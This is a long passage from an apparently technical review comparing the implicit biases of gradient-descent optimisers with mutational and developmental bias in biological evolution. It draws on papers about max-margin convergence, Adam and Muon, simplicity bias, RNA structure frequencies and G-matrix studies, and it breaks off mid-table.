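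*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Reparametrized Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) shows when gradient descent on a network's parameters is equivalent to mirror descent on the weights they produce. The main condition is that the parametrization commutes, meaning that moving the parameters along the gradient of one weight and then along that of another leads to the same place as moving in the opposite order. The map from parameters to weights must also be smooth, and small changes in the parameters must always be able to move the weights in any direction. If these conditions and a further technical one hold, and the steps are infinitely small, a single convex function describes the bias. This function depends on the parametrization and the starting values but not on the loss.

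The small network with inputs 1 and 2 and a desired output of 5 shows how much the start can matter. Let each weight be u² − v², and start all four parameters at the same value, so that both weights begin at zero. Using the formula from Li and colleagues, the final weights are:

| Starting value of every parameter | First weight | Second weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.03 | 2.48 |
| 0.7 | 0.81 | 2.10 |
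| 10 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

All three solutions fit the training example. With large starting values, the result is the same as for gradient descent on the weights themselves.

The equivalence fails for matrix factorization, in which the model is a product of two weight matrices. Li and colleagues prove that, in general, no fixed convex function can describe the path of gradient descent there. For a population, the commuting condition would mean that selecting on two traits in turn has the same result in either order. A constant G matrix satisfies this condition, but one that changes under selection may not.

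### Training that never reaches a minimum

Classification networks usually train on the logistic loss or similar losses, which keep falling as the network becomes more confident but never reach zero. If the data are linearly separable, meaning that some weighted sum of the inputs classifies every training example correctly, the weights grow forever, but their direction converges.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, prove that gradient descent on a linear classifier approaches the direction with the maximum margin. The margin is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest training example. After t steps,

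w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t)

where ŵ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder ρ stays bounded for almost all datasets. The reason is that the loss falls exponentially with confidence, so the examples nearest the boundary eventually supply almost all of the gradient.

The theorem requires separable data, a smooth loss with an exponential tail and a small enough step size. Unlike the ridge result, it holds for any starting point. *Convergence of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Nacson, Lee and colleagues, 2018) extends it to a wide family of losses and to linear networks of any depth, but shows that it fails if the loss falls too slowly at high confidence.

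Gunasekar and colleagues generalise the theorem to steepest descent, which takes whichever step lowers the loss fastest for its length. Under the exponential loss, each way of measuring length leads to the maximum margin by that measure. AdaGrad is an exception. It divides each parameter's gradient by the root of the sum of its past squared gradients, and those sums approach finite limits, so the first few steps can permanently affect the final direction of the weights.

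These theorems have no close biological counterpart, because no organism's traits can grow forever.

### Learning one component at a time

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning in deep linear neural networks*, solve a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. They split the relationship between inputs and desired outputs into components, each linking one pattern of inputs to one pattern of outputs with a strength s. If u is how much of a component the network has learned, then

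τ du/dt = 2u(s − u)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. The factor s − u is the gradient, and 2u acts as a metric that grows with what the network has already learned. Each component stays near zero for a while, then rises quickly and levels off. The time this takes is roughly proportional to 1/s.

If the two components have strengths of 10 and 1 and both start at 0.001, the network has learned only 0.4% of the weak component when it has learned 99% of the strong one. A network with a single layer of weights would lack the factor 2u, so the gap between each component and its final value would shrink by the same fraction in any given time. A trait whose genetic variance rose in proportion to its average would evolve like a component in the two-layer network.

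The solution assumes uncorrelated inputs with equal variance, tiny steps, and small starting weights that match between layers and keep the components separate. In simulations, linear networks that started from small random weights followed the predicted curves fairly closely. A nonlinear network trained on the same task did too, although Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

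A network with enough hidden units eventually learns every component, so the order in which it learns them affects only speed. If the hidden layer has fewer units than there are components, the network ends up with only the strongest ones. Further training doesn't add the rest because the network can't represent all the components at once.

Spectral bias is a related tendency to learn the slowly varying parts of a function before the rapidly varying parts. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent Toward the Rich Learning Regime* (2026) cites work that traces this bias to the eigenvalues of the tangent kernel. With squared error and a constant kernel, the error along each of the kernel's eigenvectors shrinks at a rate equal to the step size times that eigenvector's eigenvalue.

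The choice of coordinates determines whether this unevenness comes from the metric or the curvature. In output space, the squared error curves equally in every direction, so all of the unevenness comes from the kernel, which acts as the metric. In parameter space, plain gradient descent has a uniform metric, and the same rates come from the curvature, given by the Hessian.

Spectral bias varies with the network's design and the optimiser. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* (2026) notes that its strength depends heavily on the activation function and that ReLU units weaken it. *Spectral Bias Reduction in Local Gated ReLU Architectures* (2026) writes the learning rates as a product of an architecture factor and an optimiser factor. With the right preconditioner, these factors cancel and the learning rates no longer depend on frequency, except for an effect at the boundary.

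### Adam, Muon and practical settings

A population responds twice as strongly when selection is twice as strong. Many modern optimisers don't respond in proportion to the gradient, because they rescale it by its own size. When each step uses all the data, Adam eventually moves every parameter by about the same amount. On separable data, it approaches the maximum margin for weights whose largest absolute value is fixed. For a single example with inputs 1 and 2, gradient descent would bring the weights towards a ratio of 1 to 2, while this version of Adam would bring them towards equality.

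Baek, Song and Yun (2025), in *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, prove that this bias can disappear when Adam uses one example at a time. Adam then scales its steps using the squared gradients of individual examples instead of the square of their average. On specially constructed datasets, it approaches the same solution as gradient descent. On other datasets, the data determine which kind of margin it maximises. Signum, which uses only the sign of a running average of gradients, keeps its bias at any batch size if the average covers enough steps.

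Muon is an optimiser that developers use to train large language models. In its ideal form, it splits the gradient for each weight matrix into components like those of Saxe and colleagues and makes them all the same size. Earlier work showed that ideal Muon maximises the margin among weights whose largest component has a fixed size. In *From Spectral to Frobenius*, Wu, Mansouri and Zhu (2026) prove that, on separable data, practical Muon instead approaches the same solution as gradient descent.

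The cause is a constant, 10⁻⁷ by default, that prevents division by zero. Muon divides the gradient by its size plus this constant, then runs a few rounds of an approximate equalising procedure. Once the gradient is much smaller than the constant, the division no longer normalises it, and the equalising rounds just multiply it by a fixed number.

Wu and colleagues illustrate this with a single example whose inputs are 2 for the first weight and 1 for the second. Gradient descent gives the weights a ratio of 2 to 1, and ideal Muon gives 1 to 1. With the usual five rounds and no constant, the first weight ends up between 5/9 and 3/4 of the second, so the smaller input gets the larger weight. Adding the constant brings the ratio to 2 to 1 in the long run. The proof covers only linear classification with all the data used in every step, and a real training run may stop long before its gradients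 are small enough for the constant to matter.

Muon also changes the order of learning. According to *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026), its idealised form learns all the components of a deep linear network at the same speed, so each takes time proportional to the square root of its strength and the weakest finish first. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that noise from small batches makes Muon learn the strongest components first again. This matters for simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions, because learning components in order is one proposed source of it. Another is the amount of parameter space that simple functions occupy.

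*Optimizer Geometry Sets the Pace* (2026) concludes that no single ranking of optimisers by their preference for simple solutions is adequate, because this preference changes with the stage of training and with settings meant only for numerical stability. A description of Adam's bias therefore needs to specify the training stage and these settings, much as a description of a G matrix needs to specify the population.

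Evidence from nonlinear networks is more limited but also indicates that optimisers affect the solution. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three scrambled versions of a handwritten-digit dataset, one after another. Networks trained with Shampoo, an optimiser whose preconditioner links different parameters, forgot less of the earlier versions than those trained with AdamW (a variant of Adam) or stochastic gradient descent, and their internal representations occupied fewer dimensions. Pascanu and colleagues present these tests as closer to thought experiments than to firm results. In financial forecasting, *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) reports that different optimisers produced different functions even when their test losses were statistically indistinguishable.

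### Flat directions that change nothing

Along some ridges in parameter space, every point computes the same function. For example, doubling the weights going into a ReLU unit and halving the weight coming out leaves the network's output unchanged for every input. In *Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks*, Dong and Cheng (2026) propose treating all such equivalent parameter settings as a single point, which gives a quotient space. Curvature measured in this space excludes flat directions that come only from redundant parameters, and an implicit bias is a preference among functions rather than among parameter settings that compute the same function.

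The copies can still differ in how they respond to training. If a weight is the product uv, its metric under gradient descent is u² + v². The pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) both give a weight of 1, but the metric is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second, so the next small step changes the weight about 50 times as much for the second pair. Populations with the same average traits can likewise have different G matrices.

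Noise can also make training prefer some copies and some functions over others. In *Understanding and inverse design of implicit bias in stochastic learning*, Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026) show that when a positive weight is written as the product uv, noise that is equal in all directions has the same effect as adding a multiple of log(uv) to the loss. This favours small weights. They also predict that u and v will become equal in size.

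With infinitely small steps and no noise, gradient descent would preserve the difference u² − v², as Saxe and colleagues point out, so an unbalanced pair would never become balanced. In the experiments of Aladrah and colleagues with a small ReLU network, the incoming and outgoing weights of each unit became balanced, a process that continued after the loss had levelled off. Real minibatch noise varies with direction, so the exact form of the extra term may not carry over to ordinary training.

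### Stopping early

The solvable models support different meanings of constraint:

| Model | Effect of a long run | Effect of stopping early |
|---|---|---|
| One optimum, metric positive in every direction | Slower change only | Slow directions remain unfinished |
| One optimum, metric zero in some direction | A barrier in that direction | The same barrier, plus unfinished slow directions |
| Ridge of equal optima | The metric and the start affect the endpoint | The process may not have reached the ridge |
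| Separable data with logistic loss | The optimiser affects the final direction | The start still affects the direction |
| Deep linear network, wide hidden layer | Slower learning of weak components | Weak components are missing |
| Deep linear network, narrow hidden layer | A barrier to all but the strongest components | Even some of those may be missing |

Most training runs stop before they converge, so a difference in learning speed can become a difference in the final solution. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists stopping time among the factors that determine which solution training reaches, along with initialization, step size, noise and preconditioning.

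If both errors start at 1, the earlier loss with curvatures of 100 and 1 is half of 100 + 1, or 50.5. One step of plain gradient descent reduces it by 99%, to 0.49, but shrinks the shallow error by only 1%. An optimiser that reduced both errors at the same rate would reach the same loss when each error was about 0.1. If both runs stopped there, they would have equal losses but very different errors, even though both would converge to the same optimum if training continued. The remaining shallow error might matter a great deal on new inputs even if it matters little on the training data.

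The same thing happens with spectral bias. *Neural Spectral Bias and Conformal Correlators I* notes that rapidly varying errors can remain after the loss has effectively stopped falling. The effect is more extreme on separable data, where Soudry and colleagues show that the loss falls roughly as 1/t, while the error in the direction of the weights usually falls only as 1/log t. Going from a thousand steps to a million cuts the loss about a thousandfold but only halves the error in direction.

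A population keeps evolving, but its environment may change before the slow traits reach their optimum. If the round peak in the earlier example moved after five generations, the population would start adapting to the new peak with 92% of the first adaptation and 18% of the second complete. Likewise, a network may start a new training stage with some things from the last stage only partly learned.

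## Simulations of how often each outcome is produced

The models so far describe traits and weights that change gradually, but many mutations replace one distinct form with another. For example, changing one letter of an RNA sequence can make the molecule fold differently. Mutational accessibility here is the proportion of random mutations that produce a given form. In simulations, this proportion can matter more than fitness.

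### Many genotypes, few phenotypes

A genotype-phenotype map assigns a phenotype to every possible genotype. RNA is a useful example because software can predict a short molecule's secondary structure (which of its letters pair up) from its sequence. There are about 1.1 trillion RNA sequences of 20 letters, but *The arrival of the frequent* (Schaper and Louis, 2014) counts only 11,219 structures among them. A small fraction of these structures accounts for most of the sequences, an unevenness that biologists call phenotype bias.

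A simplified calculation shows how phenotype bias can arise. If all other positions are free, about one sequence in a thousand produces a structure that needs particular letters at 5 positions, but only about one in a million produces a structure that needs them at 10. *A simple model captures key characteristics of biological non-deterministic genotype-phenotype maps* reports phenotype bias even in maps where one genotype can produce several phenotypes.

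Let φ be the probability that a random mutation changes the current phenotype into a particular new one, averaged over all the genotypes that produce the current phenotype. In a large, diverse population of N individuals, each with L letters that mutate at rate μ, the new phenotype appears about NLμφ times per generation. The median wait for its first appearance is therefore

T = ln 2 / (NLμφ)

In a small or nearly uniform population the formula changes, but the wait is still inversely proportional to φ.

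Schaper and Louis simulated 100 individuals that started with a common 20-letter structure. The most accessible alternatives appeared within about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, over 42% of the structures one mutation away from some version of the starting structure had still not appeared. They estimate that finding them all would take more than 10 trillion generations.

### How a common phenotype beats a fitter one

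To see how this affects adaptation, Schaper and Louis simulated 1,000 individuals with 12-letter RNA and made two other structures fitter than the starting one. About 6.7% of mutations produced one of these structures and 0.15% produced the other. The common structure had a fitness advantage of 0.2%, while the rare one's advantage varied between simulations. No single mutation could turn the common structure into the rare one.

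Suppose that the rare structure's advantage is ten times as large, at 2%, and that each letter mutates once in 100,000 generations. A rough calculation then goes as follows:

1. Mutation produces the common structure about once every 120 generations and the rare one about once every 5,600.
2. Most new mutants die out by chance, even if they are fitter. The probability that a mutant's descendants take over the population is about twice its fitness advantage, or 0.4% for the common structure and 4% for the rare one.
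3. The average wait for a mutant that takes over is therefore about 31,000 generations for the common structure and 140,000 for the rare one.
4. The common structure takes over first more than four times out of five. The population is then on a separate fitness peak, with no single mutation leading to the higher one.

Schaper and Louis call this the arrival of the frequent. In their simulations, the common structure was much more likely to take over even when the rare one was much fitter. The common structure also tended to appear in bursts, because a nearly uniform population keeps producing the same mutants until it drifts to a new genotype. The bursts gave it more chances than the rough calculation predicts.

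The calculation follows an argument that Yampolsky and Stoltzfus made in 2001. Population geneticists had long reasoned that mutation is too rare to overcome selection. This is true if the competing variants are already present, because selection then changes their frequencies much faster than mutation can. If the population has to wait for new variants, the odds that the common one wins are roughly

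(φ of common / φ of rare) × (advantage of common / advantage of rare)

In the RNA example, the common structure is 45 times as accessible as the rare one, so the rare one would need about 45 times the fitness advantage to have an even chance of prevailing. Under the phenotypic gambit, the fitter structure would always prevail.

At higher mutation rates, the rare structure appears often enough for its fitness to matter more. But it also loses more offspring to harmful mutations, because fewer of its neighbouring genotypes produce the same structure. Biologists call this effect the survival of the flattest.

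In 2024, Martin, Camargo and Louis reported simulations of biomorphs, branching stick figures that the biologist Richard Dawkins designed to illustrate the power of natural selection. A handful of numerical genes determine each figure's shape. Random mutations produced some figures far more often than others, with a strong bias toward simple ones. In simulated populations, moderately fit figures that appeared often could take over before fitter but rarer ones, an effect called the arrival of the frequent.

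### RNA shapes in nature

Phenotype bias also predicts which RNA shapes occur in real organisms. In *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*, Dingle, Ghaddar and colleagues (2021) compared random sequences with natural non-coding RNA at six lengths from 40 to 126 nucleotides. They predicted how each sequence folds and grouped the predicted structures into coarse shapes.

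The natural molecules that were 55 letters long had 63 shapes, out of an estimated 10 million possible. Five million random sequences of that length produced 183 shapes, including all 63 natural ones. The natural molecules that were 126 letters long had 68 shapes, out of about a trillion possible. Depending on length, between a thousand and a million random sequences were enough to produce essentially every natural shape. On a logarithmic scale, the correlation between a shape's frequency in nature and its frequency among random sequences was between 0.86 and 0.95.

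Dingle and colleagues conclude that phenotype bias, rather than natural selection, is the ultimate cause of these patterns. Errors in the folding software are unlikely to explain the match, since structures inferred by comparing related sequences, from a second database, gave similar results. However, they did not measure the fitness of any shape, so their results show that accessibility predicts which shapes evolved, but not how many of the unused shapes would have worked better.

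### Predicting mutations from complexity

If simpler phenotypes generally have more genotypes, one might predict the effects of mutation without knowing the map. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. No general method can calculate it exactly, so researchers estimate it with data compression. Dingle, Hagolani and colleagues (2025), in *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity*, tested the following limit on the probability that a mutation changes phenotype x into phenotype y:

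P(x → y) ≤ 2^(−aK(y|x) − b)

Here K(y|x) is the estimated amount of extra information needed to describe y given x, and a and b are constants. With the default values a = 1 and b = 0, a phenotype that needs 10 extra bits appears in at most about one in a thousand mutations.

They applied three increasingly strict tests to many starting phenotypes in each of several models: whether the probability falls as complexity rises, whether its upper limit falls along a straight line on a logarithmic scale, and whether that line has the predicted slope. Each percentage below covers only the starting phenotypes that passed the previous test.

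| Model | Probability falls | Straight-line limit | Predicted slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circadian rhythm | 95% | 79% | 63% |
| Abstract gene network | 88% | 54% | 68% |
| Ringed seal teeth, by cusps | 92% | 100% | 91% |
| Self-assembling tiles | 39% | 28% | 28% |
| Simplified proteins | 49% | 47% | 94% |

A second measure of tooth complexity did somewhat worse on the last two tests. The bound worked for the gene network even though random genotypes in that model do not favour simple phenotypes. K(y|x) is low when y closely resembles x as well as when y is simple, so some of the bound's success must come from small mutations usually having small effects. The bound is also only an upper limit, and many simple phenotypes are much rarer than it allows.

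*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* argues more broadly that biased mutation can make simple, symmetrical forms more common than selection alone would. In teeth and leaves, for example, mutations toward simpler shapes are more likely than those toward more complex ones.

### Random networks and simple functions

A neural network's parameter-function map assigns a function to each setting of its parameters. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, studied this map in a network with seven yes-or-no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one yes-or-no output. Seven such inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They trained the network to reproduce each of a thousand randomly chosen functions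 perfectly, so it could represent almost all of the possible functions.

They then drew 100 million random parameter settings. Some functions came up many times, whereas the same function would almost never come up twice if all were equally likely. The most probable functions were simple, and the maximum probability at each level of complexity fell roughly exponentially as complexity increased. Random networks therefore have a simplicity bias before any training, unlike spectral bias, which arises during training.

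To test whether this bias helps a network generalise, they trained one on half of the 128 input combinations and compared it with an unbiased learner that picks at random from all the functions that fit the training examples. The unbiased learner is right about half the time on new inputs, because half of those functions give each answer. The trained network did much better when the target function was simple, but its advantage disappeared as the target approached maximum complexity.

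A theorem from PAC-Bayes theory explains why volume in parameter space should matter. It bounds the errors of learners that sample from a prior distribution. Suppose one in a million random parameter settings fits all 1,000 training examples. If we keep drawing settings until one fits, its expected error on new inputs is at most about 3.2%, with 95% confidence. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters, but it applies only if the network is found by random sampling.

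Papers disagree about whether the preference for simplicity is a general principle. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) points out that any predictor favours short descriptions in some language, and sees little use in treating the bias of random networks as a stand-in for a universal one. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) likewise treats the preference as a substantive assumption about which models are good. By contrast, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) argues that keeping a network's weights small is already a very strong preference for algorithmic simplicity, but its result concerns deliberately minimising the weights rather than drawing them at random.

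### Does training resemble random sampling?

The bias of random networks explains the behaviour of trained ones only if training picks solutions in a similar way. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training a network a million times to classify handwritten digits as odd or even. Each run used stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on 10,000 images until the network classified them all correctly. After each run, they recorded the network's answers on 100 test images, which can be labelled in about 10³⁰ ways.

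Randomly sampled parameters would almost never fit 10,000 images, so Mingard and colleagues estimated the results of random sampling with a Gaussian process, which describes infinitely wide networks with random parameters. The same few dozen sets of answers made up 90% of the probability under both random sampling and training, and their probabilities usually agreed to within a factor of ten. The average test error was 1.61% for random sampling and 1.88% for training. An approximation based on the tangent kernel matched training less closely, missing answers that made up about a third of training's probability.

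These results suggest that architecture matters more than the optimiser for this task, although Mingard and colleagues also found smaller differences between optimisers. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) supports the role of architecture by changing it directly. The study moved random networks between an ordered and a chaotic regime to vary their bias towards simple functions. Each network's bias, combined with how well functions fit the data, accurately predicted what SGD learned on yes-or-no functions.

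Direct tests have given conflicting results. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reports that Peleg and Hein guessed parameters until a network fitted a training set of up to 32 examples, and found that such networks generalised worse than trained ones. Yang and colleagues used larger datasets and another sampling method, and found that networks from most of the parameter space that fitted the data generalised about as well as trained ones, or better.

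Pakman and colleagues suspected that the amount of data explained the difference. They studied image classifiers whose weights could only be 1 or −1, with roughly 76,000 to 152,000 parameters and training sets of 30, 300 or 600 images. They used a random walk through parameter space that avoids combinations of training and test accuracy it has already visited often. From the correction needed to even out the visits, they estimated how many networks have each combination. Across three architectures and two datasets, the advantage of gradient training over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew. This fits both earlier results, but training two-valued weights on at most 600 images differs greatly from how developers train large models.

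Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, think it unlikely that real training samples exactly from the Bayesian distribution. They favour a weaker hypothesis, that the chance of ending in a low-loss region is proportional to its volume, though the optimiser may reach some points within the region more often than others. They estimate that a random draw would match the behaviour of Pythia 31M, a small language model, with a probability of 1 in 10^360,000,000. They also found that networks that generalise badly occupy smaller regions, as the hypothesis predicts, but this does not show that training reaches regions in proportion to their volume.

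### Volume, waiting time and slope

Suppose a network has a single parameter with a value between 0 and 10. The loss is zero between 1 and 2 and between 6 and 6.1. It peaks at 3 and slopes down everywhere else toward one of these flat stretches. If we draw values at random until the loss is zero, we land in the wider stretch ten times out of eleven. Gradient descent with small steps from a random start ends there only 30% of the time, because every start above 3 leads to the narrow stretch.

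The volume of a solution can therefore be very different from the volume of starting points that lead to it. Noise can make the two results agree by carrying the parameter over the peak. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) shows that SGD would sample like a Bayesian learner if its gradient noise were constant, equally strong in all directions and of the right size. Minibatch noise usually isn't, and Scherlis and Belrose note that even a method with suitable noise would take unrealistically long. Counting arguments about AI goals have the same problem if they treat the number of possible solutions as the probability of reaching them.

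Mutation bias differs from the bias of gradient descent because a population has to wait for each new variant, whereas a gradient gives the slope for every parameter at once. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the number of training steps rose almost linearly with the complexity of the target function, while random sampling would have needed exponentially many draws. Gradient descent can therefore quickly reach a function that occupies a tiny volume of parameter space. Mutation can also make changes that gradient descent can't. If a ReLU unit outputs zero on every training input, the gradient for its incoming weights is zero, but a large random mutation could switch it on.

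A difference in learning speed is therefore the closest match for the arrival of the frequent. In the small network whose weights were products of two parameters, the faster-growing weight fitted the example first. This removed the gradient that would have made the other weight grow, just as a common phenotype can take over before a rarer one appears. But the two weights could fit the example equally well, whereas the rare RNA structure was fitter than the common one.

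### Singular learning theory

Volume is also central to singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed to analyse Bayesian models in which many parameter settings give the same predictions. Let V(c) be the volume of parameter space near a minimum where the loss is within c of its lowest value. As c approaches zero, V(c) shrinks roughly in proportion to c^λ, where λ is called the local learning coefficient. In a model with N parameters, λ is N/2 if the loss curves upward in every direction, and smaller if the minimum is degenerate, meaning that some directions are flatter than that.

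Three two-parameter losses show the effect. The last column gives the share of the square with both parameters between −1 and 1 where the loss is below 0.0001.

| Loss | λ | Share of the square |
|---|---|---|
| x² + y² | 1 | 0.008% |
| x² | 1/2 | 1% |
| x²y² | 1/2 | 5.6% |

The third loss is zero along two crossing lines, which adds a logarithmic factor to the volume but leaves λ unchanged.

With n training examples, a Bayesian learner favours solutions with a low value of nL + λ ln n, where L is the average loss per example. Suppose a simple solution has a λ of 10, and a complex one has a λ of 20 but an average loss that is lower by 0.01. The simple solution would have the lower value up to about 9,100 examples, and the complex one after that. More data can therefore change which solution is favoured even if the average loss of each stays the same.

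The biological counterpart is free fitness, which combines a phenotype's fitness with a term for how many genotypes produce it. It applies to populations that have reached a balance between mutation and selection. Schaper and Louis stress that the arrival of the frequent is a different effect, because it occurs when the fitter phenotype has rarely or never appeared. Similarly, the formula nL + λ ln n describes a Bayesian learner and need not describe a gradient descent run too short to explore the landscape.

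Scherlis and Belrose add that λ measures only how quickly the volume shrinks as the loss approaches zero, not how large the volume is. Two solutions with the same λ can have very different volumes at any realistic loss, as the last two rows of the table show.

### Learning theory applied to evolution

Some biologists have applied ideas from machine learning to evolution. In *How evolution learns to generalise*, Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017) simulated gene networks that turn an embryo's pattern of gene activity into an adult form. The environment repeatedly switched between three target forms from a family of eight, all built from the same modules, such as wings, which could be present or absent. They then gave the evolved networks random embryonic patterns and recorded which adult forms developed.

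Some evolved networks mostly reproduced the three forms that selection had favoured, like a machine learning model that memorises its training data. Noisy environments and a fitness penalty for connections between genes made networks more likely to produce the other members of the family. Engineers similarly add noise or penalise large weights to stop neural networks from overfitting. The evolved networks generalised worse when the environment switched very quickly or very slowly.

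In this model, selection changes the genotype-phenotype map, which changes the variation available to later selection. Phenotype bias can then help adaptation rather than hindering it, provided that new environments resemble old ones. This resemblance was guaranteed in the simulations because every target was built from the same modules. *Evolutionary Connectionism* goes further and describes the evolution of developmental organisation as equivalent to a form of reinforcement learning.

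*Fitness and Overfitness* (Rappeport and Nitzan, 2025) starts from an exact mathematical match between natural selection and Bayes' rule. When types of organism reproduce in proportion to their fitness, each type's new share of the population is proportional to its old share times its fitness. Bayes' rule has the same form, with hypotheses in place of types and the probability of the evidence given each hypothesis in place of fitness. In the paper's simulations, organisms respond to environmental cues, and more complex organisms have more adjustable parameters in their responses.

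The fittest organism in any one generation usually belonged to the most complex class, but the class that eventually dominated was about as complex as the environment. For example, if a simple type always has a fitness of 0.8 and two complex types alternate between 1 and 0.2, with one high when the other is low, then one of the complex types is the fittest in every generation. But over two generations the simple type multiplies by 0.64 and each complex type by 0.2. Rappeport and Nitzan call this disadvantage of complex types "overfitness", by analogy with overfitting.

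The match with Bayes' rule depends on leaving out mutation. Every type in the model is present from the start, and its starting share plays the role of a Bayesian prior. A type absent at the start can never appear, however fit, so the model cannot show whether mutation would have produced it. The model is closer to Bayesian inference than to gradient descent because it compares many fixed candidates instead of adjusting one. The simplest classes grow fastest at first because their average member is fitter and the best complex types have not yet spread. When the environment changes often, this early lead matters more, and simpler organisms tend to outcompete complex ones.

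## Evidence from organisms on whether genetic covariance directs evolution

If genetic covariance directs evolution, related species should differ most in the trait combinations that vary most within each species. Comparative studies have repeatedly found this pattern, in some groups after tens of millions of years of divergence. Biologists still disagree about the cause, because natural selection could also produce it in several ways.

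### Divergence along gmax

Schluter (1996), in *Adaptive Radiation Along Genetic Lines of Least Resistance*, measured the angle between gmax and the direction in which related populations or species differ. An angle of 0° means that all of the difference lies along gmax. Schluter calculated that, for five traits, randomly chosen directions would be about 68° apart on average.

The first test used three-spined sticklebacks, small fish that colonised the lakes and streams of British Columbia at the end of the last ice age. Schluter estimated the G matrix of one population from 67 families. Slender fish with narrow mouths and many long gill rakers (comb-like structures that strain food from the water) were at one end of gmax, and deep-bodied fish with wide mouths and few, short rakers were at the other. Populations differed from each other in almost the same direction, 18° from gmax. Across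 23 comparisons that also included finches, sparrows, flycatchers and mice, the average angle was 35°.

In theory, this bias should fade as each population turns away from gmax and toward its fitness peak. In Schluter's data, the angle seemed to widen with the time since two species separated, but the trend was not statistically significant. The bias appeared to last at least four million years, the longest separation in the data. Species that diverged in directions far from gmax also diverged less.

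*Adaptive radiation along a deeply conserved genetic line of least resistance* (McGlothlin, Kobiela and colleagues, 2018) later reported the bias over a period about ten times as long. The researchers bred seven species of Caribbean *Anolis* lizard, whose lineages separated 20 to 40 million years ago, and estimated a G matrix for each species from X-rays of 2,904 young lizards. The main direction of divergence, which largely reflects limb length, was 21° from the axis of greatest genetic variance that the species shared. Fewer than one in a thousand pairs of random directions are this close. Trait combinations with twice the genetic variance had about 2.6 times the variance among species. The G matrices had changed, but mostly in overall size and along much the same axis.

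Opedal, Armbruster and colleagues (2022), in *Evolvability and trait function predict phenotypic divergence of plant populations*, compared 314 populations of 33 plant species. They defined evolvability as additive genetic variance divided by the square of the trait's average, so that traits of very different sizes could be compared. A 10% increase in evolvability was associated with a 9.8% increase in the variance among populations. Median divergence was about 18% for vegetative traits, such as leaf size, and 7% for floral traits. Together, evolvability and trait function explained about 40% of the variation in divergence.

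In *Evolvability predicts macroevolution under fluctuating selection*, Holstad, Voje and colleagues combined data on living organisms with 589 series of fossils. The fossil samples were 10 to 7.6 million years apart. Fossils provide no direct genetic data, so they estimated evolvability from visible variation, using the ratio of evolvability to visible variation in living organisms. A 1% increase in evolvability was associated with 0.46% more divergence among living populations, 0.42% among fossil samples and 0.36% among living species.

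These slopes are shallower than the one for plants at least partly because Holstad and colleagues measured divergence as a percentage difference, whereas Opedal and colleagues used a variance, which is a squared difference. Doubling the slopes to allow for this gives 0.92, 0.84 and 0.72. Evolvability explained 30% of the variation in divergence among populations but only 12% among species, as expected if its influence fades with time.

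### Fly wings over 185 million years

The longest record covers 40 million years of wing evolution in the fruit fly family. In 2017, David Houle and colleagues reported that the M matrix of *Drosophila melanogaster* predicts how wing shape diverged across the family over that time. The rate of divergence in each direction was almost exactly proportional to the variance that new mutations add in that direction.

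*Developmental bias predicts 60 million years of wing shape evolution* (Rohner and Berger, 2023) reached a similar result without studying mutations. A fly's left and right wings share the same genes and environment, so differences between them show which changes in shape arise most easily from random disturbances in development. In the black scavenger fly *Sepsis punctum*, the directions with the most left-right variation also had the most genetic variation and the most divergence among 36 related taxa. Left-right variation in *S. punctum* also explained 76% of the variation between directions in the M matrix of *D. melanogaster*, although the two species' lineages separated about 64 million years ago.

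Recent adaptation followed this pattern less closely. *S. punctum* populations at different latitudes differ in wing shape, probably because of adaptation to climate. The direction of this difference accounted for 14% of the developmental variation, compared with 5% for a random direction and 24% for shape changes that accompany changes in size. If developmental bias were only a temporary constraint, the match would be closest for recent changes.

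Rohner and Berger (2025), in *Macroevolution along developmental lines of least resistance in fly wings*, extended the comparison to 933 species and 185 million years of evolution, taking many measurements from published photographs and drawings. Divergence among fly families again correlated strongly with mutational variance (0.89) and developmental variance (0.87). A direction with ten times the mutational variance had about 4.6 times the variance among families.

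### Slow change despite plentiful variation

A shortage of genetic variation in some directions probably doesn't explain these results, because flies have far more variation than they seem to use. If wing shape changed only by genetic drift, the variance among lineages would grow each generation by twice the variance that new mutations add. Rohner and Berger found that it had grown about 10,000 times more slowly than drift predicts in each of the ten directions they analysed. The true gap is larger, because they assumed one generation a year and most flies have more. Since variance is a squared distance, a 10,000-fold gap means that species are about a hundredth as far apart as drift would have taken them.

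Selection could also have moved traits much faster than the fossil record shows. Holstad and colleagues calculated that a trait with moderate evolvability under moderate selection would need 29 generations to change by 5%, the median divergence in their fossil data. The median time between their fossil samples was 35,115 years.

The amount of variation in a direction therefore predicts how far species diverge in it, even though there is enough variation in every direction for much faster evolution. Biologists have proposed four main explanations:

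| Explanation | Why divergence matches variation | Further prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic constraint | Populations respond faster to selection where they have more variation | Evolution is slower away from gmax, and the match fades with time |
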